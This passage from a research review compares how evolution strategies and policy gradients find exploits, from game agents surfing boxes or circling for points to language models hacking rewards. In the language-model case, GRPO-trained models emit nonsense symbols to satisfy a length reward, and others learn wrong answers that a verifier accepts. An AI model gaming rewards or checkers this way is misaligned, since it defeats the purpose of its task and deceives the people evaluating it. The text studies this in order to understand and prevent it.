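Policy gradients can also find exploits that take several steps. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities, with no noise added to the weights.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, at every step, each seeker gets a reward of 1 if any hider is in view and −1 if all the hiders are hidden, and the hiders get the opposite. The agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no direct reward for doing so.

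Each team's new strategy forced the other team to adapt.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps to the shelters and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride to the shelters on boxes |
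| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. The seekers' answer, box surfing, takes five steps:

1. Bring a box to a locked ramp at the edge of the arena.
2. Climb the ramp and move onto the box.
3. Grab the box while standing on it.
4. Move towards the shelter. The box comes along, because the simulation lets agents push themselves forward even when they aren't touching the ground.
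5. Get into the shelter, where the hiders are in view.

The seekers earn little for the first four steps unless they happen to see a hider, but they had already practised most of these steps. They had been climbing ramps for more than 250 million games. They also had plenty of practice moving boxes, because all the agents shared one set of weights and the same network had learned to build shelters as a hider. Only grabbing a box from above and riding it was new. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate weights also reached all six stages but needed more experience.

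A rough calculation shows how much these skills matter. Suppose the seekers complete each of the five steps with probability 0.05 once the hiders lock the ramps. They would complete all five about once in 3 million games, or about 84 times in the 270 million games before box surfing became established. If they instead had to get 60 separate actions right, each with probability 0.5, they would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ games.

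The random layout may also have helped, since in some games a box starts close to a locked ramp, which shortens the sequence. Baker and colleagues report that fewer stages appeared when they made the layouts less random, but they don't show that these shorter sequences were the reason.

At 240 steps per game, 380 million games come to about 91 billion steps of experience. The amount of data per update also mattered. The researchers' standard setting used 64,000 short sequences of ten steps. According to OpenAI, where most of them worked, agents trained with 16,000 or 8,000 sequences didn't reach the stage of locking the ramps within the allotted number of games, so they might have reached it later.

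The hide-and-seek results therefore show that policy gradients can find exploits with several steps. They don't show that policy gradients are as efficient as ES, because Baker and colleagues didn't train ES agents in the same arena. They also tested agents with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. These agents moved boxes a lot when the bonus depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents observed. Competition between the teams gave the agents a reason to keep using objects without anyone telling them which objects mattered.

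According to Packt Hub, the agents also found shorter tricks. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Running in one direction for a long time is the kind of behaviour that weight noise should easily produce, but these agents learned it with ordinary action sampling.

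### The boat that circled for points

An exploit in the boat-racing game CoastRunners looks long but consists of short, rewarded pieces. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the player earns points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

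The agent had to leave the normal route, enter the lagoon, hit a target and keep turning. It was rewarded as soon as it hit the first target, long before it had learned to complete the circle. Each further target also gave a reward, so the agent could improve its timing one hit at a time. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a reward for progress towards a goal, and notes that they changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

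Almost any exploration method could find this exploit if the boat reached the lagoon often enough. OpenAI doesn't name the learning algorithm in its account, so this example isn't evidence for or against policy gradients in particular.

### Bugs at the end of a skilled game

Agents can also reach bugs by becoming good enough at the game. *First return, then explore* (2020) introduced Go-Explore, a method in which agents return to promising states before exploring further. The paper reports a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that resets the score to zero after a million points, which the Atari simulator passes on as a reward of minus a million. Nobody had noticed the bug in earlier work because no agent had come close to that score. The paper also describes agents that learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, much like the jumps off the pyramid, because losing a life carried no penalty.

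*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another bug in the same game that gives endless reward. In the middle room of a level, the agent jumps left from a rope and touches the platform where a skull rolls back and forth. A key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it, return and repeat the trick. The researchers found the bug during a tree search run separately from policy training. They had to add a check that recognises the room on the screen and abandons any branch of the search that collects the reward.

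The agents could reach both bugs without ES because the search method preserved progress, so each new attempt began close to the unexplored part of the game.

### What the collected cases leave out

The number of reported exploits depends on how many runs people make and how closely they watch. Suppose ES and a policy gradient method each have a 5% chance per run of finding a particular bug. A group that runs ES 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing the bug at least once, while a group that runs the policy gradient method ten times has a 40% chance. ES would then look better at finding the bug in published reports, even though the two methods are equally likely to find it in any one run.

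*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) avoids part of this problem by reporting every run. The researchers trained agents to score goals in the ice hockey game NHL26, repeating standard reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds. Nine runs found one way of shooting and 11 found another, all from similar positions. Their method, RAID, changes the reward to favour strategies that differ from those it has already found. RAID found both shots and eight more.

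The 20 agents' lack of variety fits Salimans and colleagues' observation that TRPO produced only ordinary gaits. But RAID increased the variety by changing the reward, and the study didn't test weight noise. If one strategy earns the highest reward, a method that always finds it isn't necessarily exploring badly.

The other cases differ in too many ways to compare the methods. The Q*bert agents saw pixels and played alone, while the hide-and-seek agents received the positions of objects and faced opponents that kept improving. PPO also had a value function with access to the full state of the game, whereas ES doesn't use a value function. Salimans and colleagues found that ES needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most Atari games but less computation per frame, so a comparison with equal computing time would favour ES more than one with equal experience.

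### A test with a planted bug

To test whether weight noise causes agents to discover long exploits, researchers could plant a bug in a game. The bug would give a large reward at the end of a sequence of k correct actions and nothing before that. They would vary k, say from 1 to 32, and keep the rest of the game the same.

The kind of sequence matters as much as its length, so the test needs at least three versions. In the first, the agent repeats one action k times. In the second, it performs a skill the network has already learned but doesn't use at that point in the game. In the third, it performs an arbitrary sequence that includes opposite actions in states that look alike. If the covariance argument is right, weight noise should help with the repeated action and the existing skill, but do worse than independent action noise on the arbitrary sequence.

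The experiment could begin without any further training. The researchers would start every rollout from the same trained network's weights and count how often the network completes the sequence under each kind of noise in, for example, 10 million steps. They would test noise in the weights and noise in the actions, redrawing each at every step, at longer intervals or once per episode. This would measure discovery alone, unaffected by differences in learning rules.

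Researchers could match the strength of weight noise and action noise by measuring how often each changes the agent's choice of action, then adjusting the noise until the two rates are equal. In a game with buttons, this matches the noise more closely than the comparison of probabilities that Plappert and colleagues used for DQN. Researchers should also measure the rates at the point where the bug begins, since weight noise can have a large effect in one part of a game and almost none in another.

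If persistence is the cause, the success rate should fall as the researchers redraw the noise more often. Suppose the agent has to repeat an action ten times, the noise produces that action with probability 0.05, and one draw has the same effect at every step.

| One draw lasts | Chance of completing the sequence |
|---|---|
| Ten steps | 0.05 |
| Five steps | 0.0025 |
| Two steps | About 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
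| One step | About 10⁻¹³ |

A pattern like this would be hard to explain without persistence. If it appeared equally with noise in the weights and noise in the actions, it would matter little where the noise is added for that kind of sequence.

The researchers would then turn learning on and compare ES with a policy gradient. Both should start from the same network, use the same discounting, reward clipping and rules for ending an episode, and get the same number of steps in the game, including the steps of failed copies. Matching the noise exactly is difficult because ES uses the same σ to explore and to calculate its update, so lowering σ to match the action noise also changes how ES learns. Testing several values of σ would show whether the result depends on this choice.

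The researchers should record when any rollout in each run first completes the sequence, and when the unperturbed policy completes it in most games. If ES completes the sequence earlier than the other method, its advantage lies in exploration. If both methods complete it equally early but only ES learns to repeat it, the advantage lies in how ES assigns credit. The comparison should include runs that never find the sequence. If the true success rates were 20% and 50%, the researchers would need about 40 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

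No published study seems to have combined these controls, although several have planted or searched for bugs. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) planted performance bugs in two games and counted how many of 1,000 episodes reached them. A random agent rarely reached them, partly because it played badly and lost too soon. A DQN-based tester reached them much more often, but its reward encouraged it to look for them. One game had a bug on each side. An agent that tended to drift left would find the left one, but was unlikely to find both in the same episode by chance. A lasting deviation in one direction would have the same limitation.

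*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and notes that an agent may have to complete difficult tasks before it can trigger one. Its tester combines evolution with reinforcement learning and rewards both winning and exploring. The tester found three bugs that the developers hadn't known about, but because it uses both methods, it is hard to credit the discoveries to either one. *GBQA* plants bugs in games for language models to find, and the best model identified 48.39% of them. The benchmark compares models as testers and doesn't vary the noise in their weights or actions.

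The chain experiment by Plappert and colleagues comes closest to the proposed test, because it varied the distance to the reward and compared weight noise with action noise. But it tested only variants of DQN, with three seeds per setting, on a task where the correct action never changes. Adding ES, a policy gradient method and sequences where the correct action changes to that small game would take far less computation than another ten-hour run on 400 processors.

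## Reward hacking under evolution strategies and policy gradients in language models

Qiu and colleagues trained the same language model with ES and with GRPO, a policy gradient method, on the same exploitable reward. The studies of games lack this comparison. The reward favoured short answers, and GRPO sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols, while ES did not. Producing nonsense symbols here is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. If weight noise helps training methods find exploits, we might have expected ES to hack the reward and GRPO not to.

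### How well ES trains a language model

If ES could barely train these models, it would also rarely lead to reward hacking, so it matters whether ES can train them. Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They added noise to all the weights in each of 30 copies of the model, and each copy answered by choosing the most probable token at each step. They deliberately left out refinements such as reward ranking and mirrored pairs of noise.

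ES used the same settings for every model, including σ = 0.001, while the researchers tuned the policy-gradient settings separately for each model. All methods used the same total number of scored responses. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 new problems, with the best of five policy-gradient variants in the fourth column.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, first implementation | Best policy gradient | ES |
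|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 52.8% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 38.8% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES did best on all seven models, but the results also depended heavily on the software. On the two smallest Qwen models, switching to a second implementation of GRPO added about 13 points, which was more than ES's lead over the best policy-gradient method. On mathematics benchmarks, ES was competitive with, but not clearly better than, three published models trained by policy gradients.

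Other groups got a different ranking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES implementation on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO beat ES in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, their 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. Both figures are far above those in the table, so the evaluations evidently differed. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer model with 4 billion weights and found ES ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 updates, usually by a few points. Together, the studies suggest that ES and GRPO learn about equally well and that which does better depends on the setup. It is therefore unlikely that ES avoided the hack simply because it can't optimise a reward.

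### A reward for short answers

The hacking result comes from a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward for a response y was

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

where s is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. The training set had only two questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". (By the premises the answer should be yes, but the reward compares only lengths, so this hardly matters.)

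The formula does not measure whether the response is correct. For the first question, "8", "5" and "#" all earn the maximum reward of 0, while "3 + 5 = 8" loses eight points for its extra characters.

GRPO produced 30 responses per question and ES used 30 copies, so both methods used the same number of responses. Each run lasted 1,000 updates, and the researchers ran every setting with four random seeds. They varied β, the strength of GRPO's KL penalty, which lowers the objective when the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. Setting β = 0 turns the penalty off. ES had no such penalty.

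They then tested the models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France, sampling 20 responses to each. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect length and 0 is 2,000 characters off. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. A lower KL divergence means the model stayed closer to the original.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen? |
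|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

ES reached rewards similar to GRPO's while changing the model's answers less, and its runs varied much less. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times that of ES, comparing the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. For the closest pair of settings, the ratio is about five.

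The averages leave out runs in which the model hacked the reward, which may explain why GRPO's KL divergence looks lowest where there was no penalty. If those models moved furthest from the original, leaving them out lowers the average.

Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO "sometimes" hacked at the two lowest penalties. At least one of the four runs in each of those settings must have hacked, and at most two can have, because a standard deviation needs at least two runs. GRPO therefore hacked in two to four of eight runs, while ES hacked in none of the eight runs in its two settings. If only two runs hacked, both would fall in the GRPO group by chance 23% of the time. If four hacked, all four would do so about 4% of the time. The difference between the methods is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

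The clean results at β = 0.0167 don't establish that this KL penalty is strong enough to prevent hacking, either. If a quarter of runs hack, four runs in a row will be free of hacking 32% of the time.

At the lower learning rates, GRPO's responses stayed close to the original model's, whatever the penalty. GRPO reached high rewards only with a high learning rate and a weak penalty, the same conditions under which it hacked.

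Neither Abdi and colleagues nor Hoy and colleagues repeated the conciseness experiment. Their tasks reward correct answers, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim about hacking.

### Does sampling each token make hacks easier to find?

The first of Qiu and colleagues' two main explanations concerns exploration. GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to produce a single hacking action. A perturbed ES copy always picks its most probable token, so it produces a nonsense symbol only if the noise makes that symbol the most probable.

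This explanation is plausible because the hack is very short. For the arithmetic question, it is one symbol followed by the marker that ends the response. Suppose the original model produces the hack once in 10,000 responses. GRPO samples 30,000 responses to the question in 1,000 updates, so about three would be the hack even if training did not make it more likely. For an ES copy to output the symbol instead of a token with a probability of 0.9, the noise would have to raise the symbol's logit by about 9 relative to that token's.

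But sampling explains only how GRPO finds the hack. The answer "8" earns the same reward as "#", and the original model presumably produces "8" far more often, so GRPO should usually have learned the honest short answer first.

The way GRPO normalises rewards may help to explain the rest. Suppose that, late in training, 29 responses in a group are "8." with a full stop and one is "#". The nonsense response scores higher because it is one character shorter. After normalisation, a single winner among 30 otherwise tied responses gets an advantage of 5.4, however small its lead. A high learning rate then turns this small difference into a large change in the model. ES also uses z-scores, but it would reward the nonsense only if "#" were the most likely response of a perturbed copy of the model.

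Researchers could test the exploration explanation by letting the ES copies sample their tokens. If ES then began to hack, greedy token choice would have been preventing it, and the weight noise would explain less of the earlier lack of hacking. The result would also matter for PSN-GRPO and the 3PO methods, which still sample tokens and so can still draw a hacking token.

### Do hacks survive a change in the weights?

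The second explanation is that ES raises the average score of a neighbourhood of weights, as Lehman and colleagues showed with their robust walking policies. Qiu and colleagues argue that the weights around a hacked solution usually score poorly, so ES does not settle on it.

This holds for a fragile hack, but the nonsense symbol may not be fragile. Once training has given it a probability of 0.99, its logit is far above the others, and small noise in the weights will seldom change the model's choice.

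Hoy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that GRPO's solutions occupy a smaller region of weight space than those of ES. They moved a model away from its original weights in the direction that training had taken it. In GRPO's direction, accuracy on the trained task rose within a very short distance and dropped soon after the point where training had stopped. In the direction of ES, it rose slowly over a much longer distance.

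A second test in the same study suggests the opposite. The researchers averaged the final ES and GRPO weights in various proportions, and accuracy stayed close to or above the level expected from the two endpoints. Moving from GRPO's solution to the halfway point changes the weights by a vector of length about 87. A single ES perturbation of the model's 4 billion weights, at the study's σ of 0.0015, typically has length 95. GRPO's solutions can therefore tolerate a change about as large as the noise in ES, at least when the change leads towards another good solution. Random noise could do more harm, and none of these solutions exploited the reward.

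A more direct test would start from a model that had already learned to hack under GRPO. Researchers could perturb its weights with σ = 0.001 and compare the copies' average reward with that of perturbed copies of an honest, concise model. They could also continue training the hacked model with ES. If it returned to giving real answers, that would strongly support the neighbourhood explanation. If it kept printing symbols, ES probably avoided the hack only because it never found it.

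Qiu and colleagues also suggest that ES smooths a jagged reward more reliably than token sampling does, because ES adds noise directly to the weights. They note that there is still no direct evidence for this.

### Hacks that a model already knows

Some hacks don't need to be discovered during reinforcement learning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs that started from models with earlier supervised training. Because of that training, the models already produced many wrong responses that were accepted by the verifier, the program that checks answers. Each run used only 320 responses, from 20 rounds of two questions with eight responses per question.

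| Average over five seeds | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong responses among those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five seeds showed the same changes. A second starting model, trained on a different mixture of examples, ended with 98.8% of its responses accepted and 0.5% correct.

At the start, about 39% of all responses were wrong but accepted, so a group of eight contained at least one such response 98% of the time. Finding the hack was trivial, however many steps it took. Even a 100-token hack would appear in 39% of responses if its tokens had an average probability of 99.1%.

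The verifier gave correct and hacked responses the same reward, so a difference in reward does not explain the collapse in correct answers. If GRPO had strengthened both in proportion to how common they were, about 44% of the accepted responses would still have been correct at the end. A single change in the weights may make the hack more likely on every question, while correct answers require something different for each one. Rewarding the hack on one question would then strengthen it on all of them.

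If so, ES would do little to prevent it. A hack that already appears in 39% of the original model's responses will probably appear in many of its perturbed copies. The copies that use it most will score highest, so the average over the neighbourhood will favour it.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) comes closer to comparing evolution with GRPO on a hackable reward. Its models write strategies for simulated institutions, and an evaluator works out which actions each strategy triggers and scores the outcome. The study runs both GRPO and an evolutionary search with the same reward. Unlike ES, this search uses a language model to combine and rewrite the strategies themselves and doesn't change the weights, so comparing it with GRPO can't isolate the effect of weight noise.

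The example also shows that a hack's length depends on whether we count actions or tokens. A strategy may trigger only two or three actions in the simulation but take hundreds of tokens to write. For token sampling, the relevant length is the number of those tokens that are unlikely given the text before them.

### Length and robustness

The conciseness result is compatible with the expectation that weight noise finds more exploits, because exploits can differ in what it takes to find them. Token sampling is good at finding two unlikely tokens but poor at producing a long series of choices that the model disfavours and that don't make one another more likely.

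Suppose a hack requires 20 such choices, each with a probability of 0.1. Sampling would produce it once in 10²⁰ responses. If one perturbed copy in 1,000 had a tendency that made all 20 choices the most likely ones, ES would find the hack about 30 times in 1,000 updates with 30 copies each. Whether ES kept it would depend on how many nearby copies shared the tendency.

The table combines the two properties. It assumes that the original model rarely produces the hack.

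| Kind of hack | GRPO with token sampling | ES with greedy copies | Tested in language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, works over a wide range of weights | Likely to find and keep it | Keeps it if a copy finds it | Possibly, in the conciseness experiment |
| Short, works only at nearly exact weights | Likely to find and keep it | Unlikely to keep it | Possibly, in the conciseness experiment |
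| Long, a small change in the weights produces it | Unlikely to find it | May find it, and can keep it if it works over a wide range | No known comparison |
| Long, works only at nearly exact weights | Unlikely to find it | Unlikely to find or keep it | No known comparison |

The conciseness experiment belongs in one of the first two rows, but we can't tell which without measuring how noise in the weights affects the hack. ES should have its advantage in the third row, which is also the case that matters for the claim about long exploits. ES did reach the million-point bug in Q*bert, so it is not generally immune to exploits.

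A planted-bug test like the one for games would work for language models too, with the bug hidden in the answer checker and many more than four runs per setting.

### What else ES changes in the model

ES can avoid one hack and still change the rest of the model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. However, they measured their low KL divergences on eight simple questions, and later studies found larger changes elsewhere.

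Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. With ES, accuracy on Countdown was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling as training continued, to roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

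They ran this test on one model with one older benchmark, and mention the KL penalty as part of GRPO's protection. Hoy and colleagues turned the penalty off and trained a model on four tasks in succession, with 100 ES updates per task. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| | Before training | After four tasks, ES | After four tasks, GRPO |
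|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Length of the change in the weights | 0 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

GRPO preserved the model's general knowledge without a penalty, so the penalty can't be the whole reason for the difference. The IFEval result favoured ES, so the damage was uneven. ES also reduced accuracy on Countdown, the first of the four tasks. Over three seeds, it fell from 74.5% to 64.9% as the model learned the other three tasks, while under GRPO it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%.

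Nearly all of the movement under ES is random drift, because the sideways parts of successive updates add up like a random walk. After T updates the change has a typical length of

α √(T d / N)

where α is the learning rate, d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, this gives 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0.

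Drift in directions that don't affect the trained task can still affect other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model further in the direction of its ES update, its MMLU and IFEval scores declined much as they did when the model moved in a random direction. GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO moves the model only a tiny fraction as far as ES does.

According to the formula, using four times as many copies or stopping after a quarter of the updates halves the drift. However, more copies require more computation, and stopping early can reduce accuracy. On the chemistry task, the model scored 68.1% after 100 updates and 76.5% after 300.

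Hoy and colleagues confirmed the pattern that Qiu and colleagues had seen on the trained task. After training on Countdown, the KL divergence on Countdown questions was 0.21 with ES and 0.38 with GRPO. But training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a median of 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO, and the ranges over three seeds did not overlap. In one of the three GRPO runs, however, training on chemistry shifted the answers to reading questions by 4.4, far more than in any ES run.

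A reward for Countdown or for short answers doesn't measure a model's guardrails, so the guardrails could weaken through drift even if the model never hacked its reward. Researchers would have to test refusals of harmful requests directly, before and after each kind of training, because MMLU, IFEval and HellaSwag don't measure them.
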